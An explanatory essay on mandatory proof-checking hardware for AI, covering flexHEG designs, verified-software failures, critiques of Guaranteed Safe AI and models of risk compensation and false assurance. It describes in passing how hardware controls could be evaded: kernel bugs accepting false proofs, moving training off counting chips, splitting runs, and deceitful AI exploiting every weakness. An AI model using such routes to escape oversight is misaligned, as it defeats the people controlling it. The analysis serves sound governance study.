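# Risk compensation and false assurance under mandatory proof-checking hardware for AI

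## What proof-checking hardware is and why it might encourage risk

Proof-checking hardware is a chip or device that runs a program or carries out an action only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets stated rules. No such hardware is in use for AI. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed making it a legal requirement for everyone who supplies sufficiently powerful computers, to keep control of AI systems more intelligent than people. Under such a mandate, safety would depend less on the good intentions of AI developers or the character of the AI systems, because a program without a proof would not run.

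However, people may take more risks when they feel protected. A developer or government that trusts the chips to contain any AI they run may deploy AI that is more capable than it would otherwise have dared to use, or less well aligned, meaning less reliably inclined to do what its makers intend. The mandate would then improve safety less than its designers expected, and in a bad case not at all.

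### How the chip would work

Suppose a water company wants to use an AI-written program to control chlorine dosing at a treatment plant. The company rents a chip in a data centre to run the program, and the law requires chips of this class to check proofs. So the company sends the chip the program, a specification and a proof. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must or must not do, in this case that the water leaving the plant never contains more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre.

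The chip first compares the specification with the legal rules for programs of this kind, since a proof of some trivial property would be easy to supply but worthless. It then uses the program and the specification to work out the mathematical statement that needs a proof. Next, it checks that every step of the supplied proof follows from earlier ones by the permitted rules of logic, and that the last line is the required statement. If everything holds, the program runs. The chip rejects the program if any step fails or if the program has been altered since the proof was written.

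The program only sends commands to a pump, so a proof about chlorine in the water also needs a *world model*, a formal description of the program's surroundings. It describes how much chlorine the pump delivers at each setting, how fast the water flows, and how large the sensors' errors can be. The *verifier* is the component that mechanically checks the proof against the program, the world model and the specification, then accepts or rejects it. People have to decide on the specification and the world model, and a valid proof does not cover anything those two leave out.

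Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines of code and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Engineers can hope to build something that small into a chip without mistakes. A proof is valid if every step holds, even if a deceitful AI system wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write both the program and the proof, but never the checker.

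That is the main attraction of the idea, but it also raises the question of risk. The chip gives the water company a reason to run a program from an AI system that it knows to be unreliable, which it might never have considered otherwise.

### The proposal for a mandate

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, use three terms for the parts of their scheme. *Proof-carrying code* is software that contains a formal proof that it will meet certain formal specifications when run. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s for more modest guarantees, such as type safety, which stops a program from misusing one kind of data as another. A *provable contract* uses secure hardware to check compliance with a formal specification before a physical action goes ahead. *Provably compliant hardware* operates under a provable contract. If a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) is provably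 compliant, it should be able to run only proof-carrying code that meets the GPU's own specifications.

The same scheme extends well beyond data centres. Tegmark and Omohundro consider terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. Under the scheme, they would have to get past four safeguards. The design software would not release an unsafe design, the GPUs would not run uncertified AI, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drone would operate without a proof of safety.

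Tegmark and Omohundro model their proposed law on drug regulation. An American drug company has to satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration before it may market a drug, and an AI developer would likewise have to show that a potentially harmful system met standards society had agreed on. Unlike drug regulation, the law would be enforced fully automatically. All providers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that it ran no code without a proof of compliance. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this to draw large investments into AI safety, much as drug regulation makes companies pay for clinical trials. Both this expectation and the fear that firms will take more risks are forecasts about how firms will behave.

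Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots, because their inner workings look too messy for formal verification. Developers would instead use neural networks to discover methods, then turn those methods into ordinary code with a proof attached. A strict mandate would therefore shut out most present-day AI until developers managed that conversion. To let current systems run, a regulator would have to accept weaker specifications or check only the actions a system recommends, which Tegmark and Omohundro also allow for.

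They accept these burdens on logical grounds. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it is safe in some respect, there must be a way to violate that safety, and a sufficiently able adversary may find it. This argument is sound for the formal description of a computer, but it is less helpful for a program whose safety nobody has yet proved. Proof-checking hardware would block such a program even if it were safe.

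### The nearest engineering design

The closest thing to a blueprint is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor, the guarantee processor, which sits between an AI chip and the outside world and can access all data and instructions passing in or out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If anyone tries to break in, the device wipes its secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

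The guarantee processor can sign statements about what the chip has done without revealing the details. For instance, it can certify that a given model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. Optionally, a set of rules can also be installed, and the processor then blocks any workload that breaks them. The power to change the rules can be held by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

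These rules need not involve proofs of safety. Petrie and colleagues give examples such as a ceiling on training computation, an unexpired licence and an approved location. A device can check these by counting operations, reading a signature or timing a signal, but a dangerous AI system could pass all of these checks. Since the guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer, it could presumably also run a proof checker and treat "carries a valid proof" as one more rule.

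Petrie and colleagues concluded that fully automatic checking on the device is unlikely to be feasible, at least at first. One of them, David Dalrymple, had originally imagined a device that would apply an agreed ruleset on its own, without reporting to any authority. But a chip cannot observe malicious intent, and a search for security holes in software looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Many safety properties of the most advanced AI systems also haven't been defined precisely enough for a machine to check them when someone is trying to cheat. The group expects early versions to need occasional physical inspections, but it still counts wider deployment, into countries with weaker security, among the benefits.

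### How far the hardware has got

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses a four-step scale to rate 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. A "currently deployable" mechanism has functional prototypes or production systems, and a "near-term" one needs only engineering work. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and for a "speculative" one there is no clear way to build it.

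| Mechanism | What it does | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Sends people to look at data centres and chip factories | Currently deployable |
| Location tracking by software | Times signals between a chip and known servers | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | Counts the operations that a chip performs | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG claims | Produces signed records of what a chip has done | Requires R&D |
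| Hardware off-switch | Stops a chip when its authorisation runs out | Requires R&D |
| Multiparty control | Starts a training run only after several parties have signed | Speculative |

None of the 20 mechanisms checks formal proofs of safety. A chip that did so would need the tamper protection of a flexHEG, the stopping power of an off-switch, a verifier and a set of agreed specifications, so it can hardly rank above "requires R&D" and may well rank lower. For on-chip mechanisms in general, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development by leading chip firms, followed by another 4 years before enough of the chips are in use. That totals five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work.

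Some of the technology needed for proof-checking hardware already exists. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, verifies a cryptographic signature on its firmware when it starts up. A signature shows only who approved a piece of code, so the hardware would still need a way to check safety proofs about what the code can do.

Research on stronger enforcement is at an early stage. Ma and Forzani (2026) write in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that hardware enforcement still consists largely of policy proposals. Their design slows AI on command by restricting the chip's memory system. In a simulation of an older Nvidia chip, cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The design does not itself determine when a program should be slowed. AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023, so the hardware and the specifications are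 now more likely to be the obstacles.

### What the law requires

The closest thing to a chip mandate is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the United States Congress aimed at smuggling. Advanced AI chips sent abroad would need some means of showing where they are, such as location signals or stock checks, and the Commerce Department would write the rules. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the act to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, this was the last approval it needed to be added. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has good prospects, but as of 4 December it was not law.

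The Chip Security Act would require little of the chip itself. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and counts periodic audits at the buyer's site as such a mechanism. The Commerce Department could therefore require only audits, with no change to the chips. It would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

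Even so, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has since taken a partial step through its contracts. It will require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

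Other AI rules do not govern what happens inside the chip either. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but Ansari finds that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on developers to report how much computation they used. No country appears to have a law requiring chips to check proofs of safety, and no country could enforce such a law until the hardware exists.

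Nobody has observed how a developer or a government adjusts to a proof-checking mandate, so all evidence on its effects is indirect. That evidence comes from theory about how firms and states compete, from other fields in which people received a new safeguard, and from how AI developers behaved when other kinds of safeguards changed.

### Risk compensation and its relatives

Several distinct things can go wrong when people come to rely on a safeguard, and the water company can illustrate them all.

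*Risk compensation* is riskier behaviour that people adopt because a safety measure has lowered the risk, or seems to have. Once the chip guards against overdosing, the company might let the program run overnight with no engineer on duty. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because if the chip works, running the program unattended is less dangerous than it used to be, and the saving may be worth the remaining risk.

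How much this matters depends on *exposure*, which is how much, how widely and at what level of capability people use AI systems. Suppose that 100 plants use AI dosing and each has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, which gives an average of two accidents a year. A chip that halves the chance would cut the average to one. If water companies respond by extending AI dosing to 150 plants, the average is 1.5, and half of the expected gain is lost. That lost share is the *offset*, here 50 per cent. At 200 plants the offset reaches 100 per cent, and beyond that there are more accidents than before the chip arrived. A large offset means that the safeguard has failed to deliver the safety for which people adopted it, though it may still be worthwhile if the benefits of using AI dosing at more plants justify the extra accidents.

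*False assurance* is confidence in a safeguard that exceeds the protection it gives. For example, a plant manager might think the proof rules out bacteria in the water when it covers only chlorine. Unlike risk compensation, false assurance always involves a mistaken belief and need not change anyone's behaviour, although it becomes much more dangerous if the manager acts on it and starts drawing water from a dirtier river. Telling people accurately what a proof covers should reduce false assurance, but it will not affect risk compensation by people who already understood the proof.

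*Moral hazard* is extra risk-taking by someone who expects others to bear part of the loss. If the firm that sells the dosing program expects the state to compensate anyone who falls ill, it has less reason to test the program thoroughly, whatever it believes about the chip.

*Crowding out* happens when people do less of other safety work because one safeguard seems sufficient, as when the water company stops taking samples by hand. It often accompanies false assurance. Ansari warns that hardware policies that ignore determined adversaries may "create a false sense of security that delays the development of more robust alternatives".

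*Safety-washing* means presenting a product or an organisation as safer than it is in order to win trust. The seller of the dosing program would be doing this if it advertised "water that is mathematically proven safe". The seller may know exactly how little the proof covers, in which case only the customers are falsely assured. Talk of proof is easy to use in this kind of advertising. Tegmark and Omohundro liken the guarantees of provably compliant hardware to immutable laws of physics, and a salesman could easily repeat that comparison without mentioning the specification on which it depends.

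Their proposal partly answers the problem of risk compensation by calling for specifications in proportion to the risk. A water company that wanted to leave its plant unattended might then need a new proof that covered unattended operation, and without one the chip would not run the program. Such a mandate would prevent some of the riskier choices. It would still allow any that the specification did not cover, such as putting many plants under the control of one program, or keeping no one who knows how to run the pumps by hand.

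## Working out what a passed proof leaves uncovered

A passed proof establishes that a program meets its specification in the surroundings that the world model describes. It makes people safer only if several other things are also true, and the proof takes these for granted. The list is the same for the water company's chlorine program as for a rule about the largest AI systems:

- The specification captures the harm. Anything that people would regard as a disaster breaks the rule as written.
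- The world model is sound. Nothing happens in reality that the model rules out.
- The checker is correct. It never accepts an invalid proof.
- The chip matches its design. The factory built what the engineers drew and added nothing.
- The enclosure resists tampering. Nobody can open it to alter the chip or steal its keys.
- Dangerous computing happens on covered chips. People who want to break the rule have no other hardware that is good enough.

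### Going through the list for a limit on training compute

A rule that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model is among the easiest AI rules to state formally, so it shows the scheme at its best. In the flexHEG design, guarantee processors could combine their operation counts, so a company could show that a training run on thousands of chips stayed under the limit.

The specification is the weakest point of this rule. It limits the number of operations used in training, but the public worries about what the finished model can do. A model trained with fewer operations could do more harm if it used better methods or more dangerous data. The drafters also have to decide what counts as one training run. A company might train a model to just below the limit and sell it to another company that trains it further, or it might use a large model to write training text for a smaller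 one. If the specification omits such cases, the proof will still pass. Careful drafting could close some of these gaps, but as Petrie and colleagues concede, no chip can determine what people will do with the results.

The world model for this rule is fairly small because it describes only chips and the connections between them. It still depends on the assumption that every operation used to train a model runs on a device that counts operations. If a company copies a half-trained model onto a disk and finishes training it on ordinary chips, every count is accurate but the conclusion that the model is under the limit is false. As a partial remedy, Petrie and colleagues suggest configuring the devices so that models trained on them can never be moved to other hardware.

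Even a thorough proof about a processor covers only its design, not the manufactured chip. *Granite* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof about how a processor behaves and what information it leaks. The proof relies on about 700 lines that define correct behaviour, on models of the memory and the outside world, and on the software that converts the proved circuit into the language chip designers use. To check manufacturing, Petrie and colleagues propose that inspectors take some finished devices apart to compare them with the design, and that outsiders oversee the factories. Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can check only a sample this way.

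Attackers with physical access and good equipment have often extracted secrets from chips sold as secure. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions of their device to rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras, and say it could take several years to reach a very high standard of physical security.

They also expect to cover only the most compute-intensive AI, since determined people will always find some concentrations of chips without the device. A country that can make its own chips could also leave an agreement gradually by making some without the device. A limit of 10²⁶ operations reduces this problem, because a run that large needs a great many chips and is hard to hide. If better methods later allow dangerous models to be trained with far less computation, a regulator would have to lower the limit to a level where runs are easier to hide.

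A minister who hears that a company has proved its compliance could easily take this to mean more than it does:

| What the evidence establishes | What a minister might take it to mean | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The reporting chips used at most 10²⁶ operations on one run, as the rule defines a run | Nobody has trained a model above the limit | All large training runs take place on reporting chips, and nobody splits a run to escape the definition |
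| This model stayed under the limit | This model is not dangerous | Danger depends on training compute and on little else |
| The checker accepted the proof | The proof is valid | The checker has no bug that the proof's author could exploit |
| A device with a genuine key signed the count | An untouched device of the approved design did the counting | The factory followed the design and nobody has broken the enclosure |

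### Where verified software has failed

There is a record of failures for software with machine-checked proofs, but no such record for proof-checking AI chips. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent even when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers read the code and documentation, tested the systems with duplicated messages and failed disk operations, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They reported what they found to the developers, who confirmed nearly all of it.

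"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the ordinary unproved code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The study lasted more than eight months and found no bugs in the part the developers had proved correct, the intricate protocols that keep the computers in agreement.

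Most of the shim-layer bugs came from simple but false assumptions. Verdi's code treated each network read as a complete request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Verdi also erased its old backup before the new one was on disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data.

The bugs in the tools and specifications did no immediate damage, but they undermined the proofs. The tool that ran IronFleet's verifier misread its output, and if the underlying prover crashed, the tool reported that any program had passed. Fonseca and colleagues also changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew the specification left this out and did not consider it a bug, but Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect the protection.

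For comparison, the researchers looked at a year of bug reports for four mature systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unproved systems are much larger and have many more users. Even so, the proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered. The study is less helpful for estimating how often a proof-checking chip would fail, because it covers only three research prototypes and deliberately leaves out the hardware, the operating system and the core of the verifier, which would make up most of such a chip. It does suggest where to look for failures, since the prototypes' bugs clustered in a few hundred lines at the edges of the verified code. A testing kit that the researchers aimed at those edges could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

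A newer test showed the same pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Another AI agent ran more than 105 million tests on it over a weekend in 2026 and found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found a serious memory error in the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, and a way to crash the unverified part of lean-zip that reads archive files.

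Proof checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two in its kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid. Either bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. According to the Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July, a tester found one with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker who could exploit it already had simpler ways to cheat. The other, described in the Lean (2026) notes of 28 July, was worse because it also defeated the procedure Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

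That fault came to light through Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as excerpted by skybrian. The false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed another false proof that Lean appeared to accept. This time the bug was in Lean's compiler, not its kernel, and the proof exploited it through an optional shortcut that trusts the compiler. Listing the proof's assumptions in Lean would have revealed the shortcut.

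A checker of 300 lines, like the Metamath one that Tegmark and Omohundro admire, leaves less room for such mistakes. But the chip also has to read the program, match it to the right specification and act on the result. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) points out that even a verified checker may print the wrong verdict. Repairs would also be harder, because owners would have to replace a chip whose checker was fixed in silicon, while Lean's users can install a new version. Petrie and colleagues would instead use software that the device must update regularly, perhaps every three months. This makes repairs possible but gives whoever controls the updates a way to weaken the checker.

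Wrong specifications are probably a greater danger than faults in the prover. The software newsletter *Computer Things* includes prover faults only for completeness, describing them as much rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build verified software, reports 38 faulty specifications in 9 of its 43 tasks. Some contradicted each other, no program could satisfy others, and several omitted a condition on the inputs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* put every specification through human and independent review and still found real defects, some of them in published standards. It concludes that nobody can prove a specification adequate.

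A correct specification can also be much narrower than it sounds. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that a software library never crashes or misuses memory. The proofs cover only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and the calls that a test program makes, and they rely on a formal model of the processor and of Linux.

### The critics and their answers

Researchers disagree about whether such gaps defeat the whole approach. They have mostly argued about Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of designs close to Tegmark and Omohundro's, in which an AI system's outputs reach the world only after a verifier checks them against a specification and a world model. Andrew Dickson criticised the idea in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, as did Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, one of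 the flexHEG designers, answered both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Omohundro added his own answer in the comments.

Dickson's main objection is that a proof is about a description of the world, which is always simplified. He gives the example of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but this did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Hatfield-Dodds adds that using a world model does not solve this, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

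Ammann agrees that no model is perfect but argues that a safety proof only needs a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows for everything that could happen and some things that could not. For example, the chlorine program's world model can give a range for tomorrow's flow of water instead of an exact figure, as long as the program is safe at every flow in that range. This also deals with much of Dickson's complaint that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. The drawback is that the chip will reject some safe programs.

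The reply works well for pumps, where engineers know the limits, but it is less convincing for Ammann's example of a virus. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. She accepts that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. But a virus that destroyed wheat would pass, and so would one that entered cells by a route biologists had not discovered. No proof can show that a model of the world is sound, so the objection still applies wherever the science is incomplete.

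Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also call Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". They come from the engineering of aircraft and other critical systems, and observe that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that all work correctly. Engineers often miss these interactions because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly and leave out the organisations and people around it. Someone also has to choose the boundary of a world model, and could make the same mistake.

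Ammann's second line of defence is a runtime monitor, which compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He is right about an absolute guarantee, and Dickson likewise accuses the field of promising failure rates of zero. But Ammann defends something weaker, such as a proof that the chance of a part exceeding 15°C is at most 1 per cent, and backing up that kind of claim with a monitor makes sense. The monitor helps only if the system can return to a safe state in time. This is possible with a chlorine pump, which can be stopped, but not once thieves have copied an AI model, because nobody can recall the copy.

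Two of Hatfield-Dodds's objections fail against the hardware proposal. The first is that even a small neural network is far too large to verify. Omohundro largely agrees about today's language models, but his scheme doesn't require anyone to verify the network. The network may compute anything, and a gatekeeper lets its answer affect the world only if the answer comes with a valid proof about it. The second objection is that a DNA synthesiser able to prove its products harmless would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would only have to refuse all others, which a machine can do. The board then makes the hard scientific judgement, and the proof establishes only that a sequence is on its list.

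Dickson asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann would use cryptography and a device such as the flexHEG to tie each proof to a particular system, and she accepts that people would then have to trust that device. Her answer is fair, but it depends on the factory and the enclosure, which are both already on the list of assumptions.

Events have weakened Dickson's prediction that AI would help too late to matter. AI agents proved lean-zip correct, and Trail of Bits notes that Anthropic has announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Dickson did expect AI to be good at finding proofs, but he doubted that it would soon be much help with models and specifications. The evidence on that is mixed. AI agents helped find the faulty specifications in *Vero*, but there is no sign yet of a trustworthy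 formal model of anything as complicated as a human body or an economy.

For a mandate, the most important objection is about scope. Ammann recommends the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and other fields with solid science. She does not recommend it for problems that depend on what individual people do, or for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood fields to show that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to show that it is important.

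A research programme can reasonably start with narrow fields, but a mandate would apply to every powerful chip, including the many that run the language models Ammann leaves out. It is hard to see how anyone would write a formal specification for good legal advice or a kind reply to a grieving customer, though Omohundro thinks an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns answers with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. Without such a specification, a regulator would have to ban these uses or settle for a weaker specification.

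### How much the assumptions matter

The overall risk can be divided into two parts, according to whether the assumptions hold:

P(harm) = P(harm | assumptions hold) × P(assumptions hold) + P(harm | assumptions fail) × P(assumptions fail)

The vertical bar means "given that". *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses a formula of this kind to examine claims that some catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A safety argument gives the probability of harm only on the assumption that the argument is sound. When that probability is tiny, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

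Suppose the water company has a proof that the chance of a poisoning in any year is at most one in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that one of the assumptions is false, and in that case the chance of a poisoning is 10 per cent, the same as if the chip were not there. The total is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the proved figure, though still a hundred times better than having no chip. Changing the inputs shows what the answer depends on:

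| Case | Chance of a poisoning in a year |
|---|---|
| The example above | 1 in 1,000 |
| A better proof lowers the bound to one in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| The chance of a false assumption falls to 0.1 per cent | 1 in 9,900 |
| Each of the six assumptions has its own, independent 1 per cent chance of being false | 1 in 170 |

Better evidence for the assumptions makes a large difference here, while a stricter proof makes almost none. The inputs are invented, and Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster when an argument fails is especially hard to estimate. They answer the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower the risk as raise it by arguing that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will be upwards.

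They also separate three ways for an argument to fail: the background theory may be inadequate, the model of the particular case may be inadequate, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Machine-checked proof is very good at catching calculation mistakes but does little about the other two. A proof checker would have accepted the arithmetic behind the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, but the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.

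One of their cases involves Tegmark himself. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk of its destroying the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of a flaw somewhere was about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody could have known that before they made the correction.

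Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that disaster occurs only if all of them fail at once. If the water company's chip has a 1 per cent chance of resting on a false assumption and a separate daily water test has a 5 per cent chance of missing the problem, both fail only once in 2,000 cases. This figure is right only if the failures are unrelated. The false Collatz proof got past two independently written checkers because it exploited a different bug in each. Omohundro expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every weakness they can, so a regulator should not assume that separate safeguards against such systems fail by chance.

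The formula also shows when riskier behaviour could cancel the benefit of the chip. Suppose the water company trusts the proof and sends its night engineer home, and a false assumption now leads to a poisoning in 50 per cent of cases instead of 10. If the chance of a false assumption is 1 per cent, the overall risk rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, still far below the 10 per cent risk without the chip. If that chance is 30 per cent, the risk rises from 3 to 15 per cent, and the town would have been safer with no chip and an engineer on duty. The proved figure is one in a million in both cases, so the company cannot use it to tell them apart.

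## Predicting how one developer responds to a guarantee

The last example assumed that the water company would send its night engineer home once it trusted the proof. A regulator judging a mandate needs a way to predict such choices, and the easiest case to analyse is a single developer with no rivals. Trammell (2024), in *notes on risk compensation*, models this case, with a catastrophe caused by AI as the running example. He shows that a well-informed developer may respond to better safety by taking so much more risk that a catastrophe becomes more likely, but he takes no position on how large the effect is for real AI companies.

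### A developer that knows the risks

In Trammell's model the developer chooses a level of capability, C, which covers both how powerful its AI system is and how widely it deploys it. C = 0 stands for the most powerful system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so a developer at zero can still sell harmless AI. Before the developer chooses, other people have already done an amount of safety work, S. The system then either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The probability of survival is

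P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. Survival is certain at C = 0 and becomes less likely as C rises, but it falls more slowly if there has been more safety work.

The developer gets nothing after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. Trammell measures C in units of benefit, so one more unit of capability is by definition whatever makes the developer one unit better off. The constant k is the value that the developer places on life at C = 0, compared with a catastrophe. The developer therefore picks the C that maximises its expected benefit:

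V = (C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The slope of V with respect to C is

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

The first factor is always positive, so V rises while C + k is smaller than S and falls after that. The best choice is C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, even a little risky capability is a bad bargain and the developer stays at zero. When S is larger than k, putting C = S − k into the survival formula gives

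P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

For any positive k, the fraction k/S shrinks as S grows, and P shrinks with it.

With k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and the probability of survival is 0.61. If safety work doubles to S = 4, the developer chooses C = 3 and the probability falls to 0.47. If it had stayed at C = 1, the probability would have risen to 0.78. These numbers are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure S or k for a real company.

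The developer overshoots because it raises C until one more unit would reduce survival by the same proportion as it increases the benefit, C + k. Doubling S halves the proportional loss of survival from each unit of C, so C + k has to double, here from 2 to 4. Because k stays at 1, C has to more than double, from 1 to 3.

If k is zero, the developer regards life without risky AI as no better than a catastrophe, and C doubles whenever S does. The chance of survival then stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Safety work raises that chance only if k is negative, which would mean that the developer preferred a catastrophe to life without risky AI. Trammell considers a positive k the most plausible case.

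He explains the result by analogy with a government that pays for better carrot-farming technology. Carrots become cheaper, and people who regard carrots and potatoes as substitutes buy fewer potatoes. Similarly, the developer trades off capability against survival, and safety work reduces how much it must lower its chance of survival to gain capability. Aviation shows that making a technology safer can lead to more accidents in practice as well as in a model. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are today.

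### A developer that trusts the proof too much

So far the developer has known exactly how much protection it has. Suppose instead that S is 4 but a proof leads the developer to believe it is 8. The developer then chooses C = 7, and the true probability of survival is e^(−7/4), or 0.17. That probability was 0.61 before the safeguard was introduced, and 0.47 with the safeguard when the developer knew that S was 4. The fall from 0.61 to 0.47 is due to risk compensation, and the further fall to 0.17 is due to false assurance.

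Trammell shows that risk compensation can happen even when users don't overrate a safeguard. A developer that always believes there has been twice as much safety work as there has chooses C = 2S − k. Its probability of survival is lower at every S than it would be without this error, but extra safety work still moves that probability in the same direction. The developer responds more strongly to new safety work if its error grows as safety improves.

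A proof could well cause that kind of error. A developer may be cautious about an unproved system because it knows how little it understands, but then judge a proved system by the figure in the proof, which leaves out the chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false.

### Caps and licences

If the law caps C at 1, however, raising S from 2 to 4 lifts the probability of survival from 0.61 to 0.78, because the developer cannot respond to the extra safety by increasing capability. The cap works just as well if the developer believes that S is 8. Trammell therefore suggests policies that raise S and cap C together. But the cap has to be close to the developer's existing level of capability. With a cap of 2, the developer would double its capability and the probability of survival would stay at 0.61, and a cap above 3 would have no effect.

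A mandate for proof-checking hardware could resemble either version of the model. It would be a cap if it barred chips from taking part in any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It would be closer to a licence if it let chips run any program with a valid proof, because each unit of capability would then seem safer and the developer would decide how many units to take.

A real mandate may well be both a cap and a licence. Until someone proves a program safe, the chip blocks it, which amounts to a cap of zero. Once a proof exists, the owner may run the program on as many chips as they can pay for. As AI gets better at finding proofs, a law that starts out close to a ban could become a licence without anyone amending it.

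Caps can also miss part of C, which in the model includes how widely a developer deploys its system. A limit on training operations, for example, does not restrict the number of copies in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that firms may expand output under an intensity standard, which limits harm per unit of output. A company that may use only a fixed share of its computing power for more capable models could likewise buy more computing power. A proof about one running program is also an intensity standard, since it restricts what each copy does but not how many copies run.

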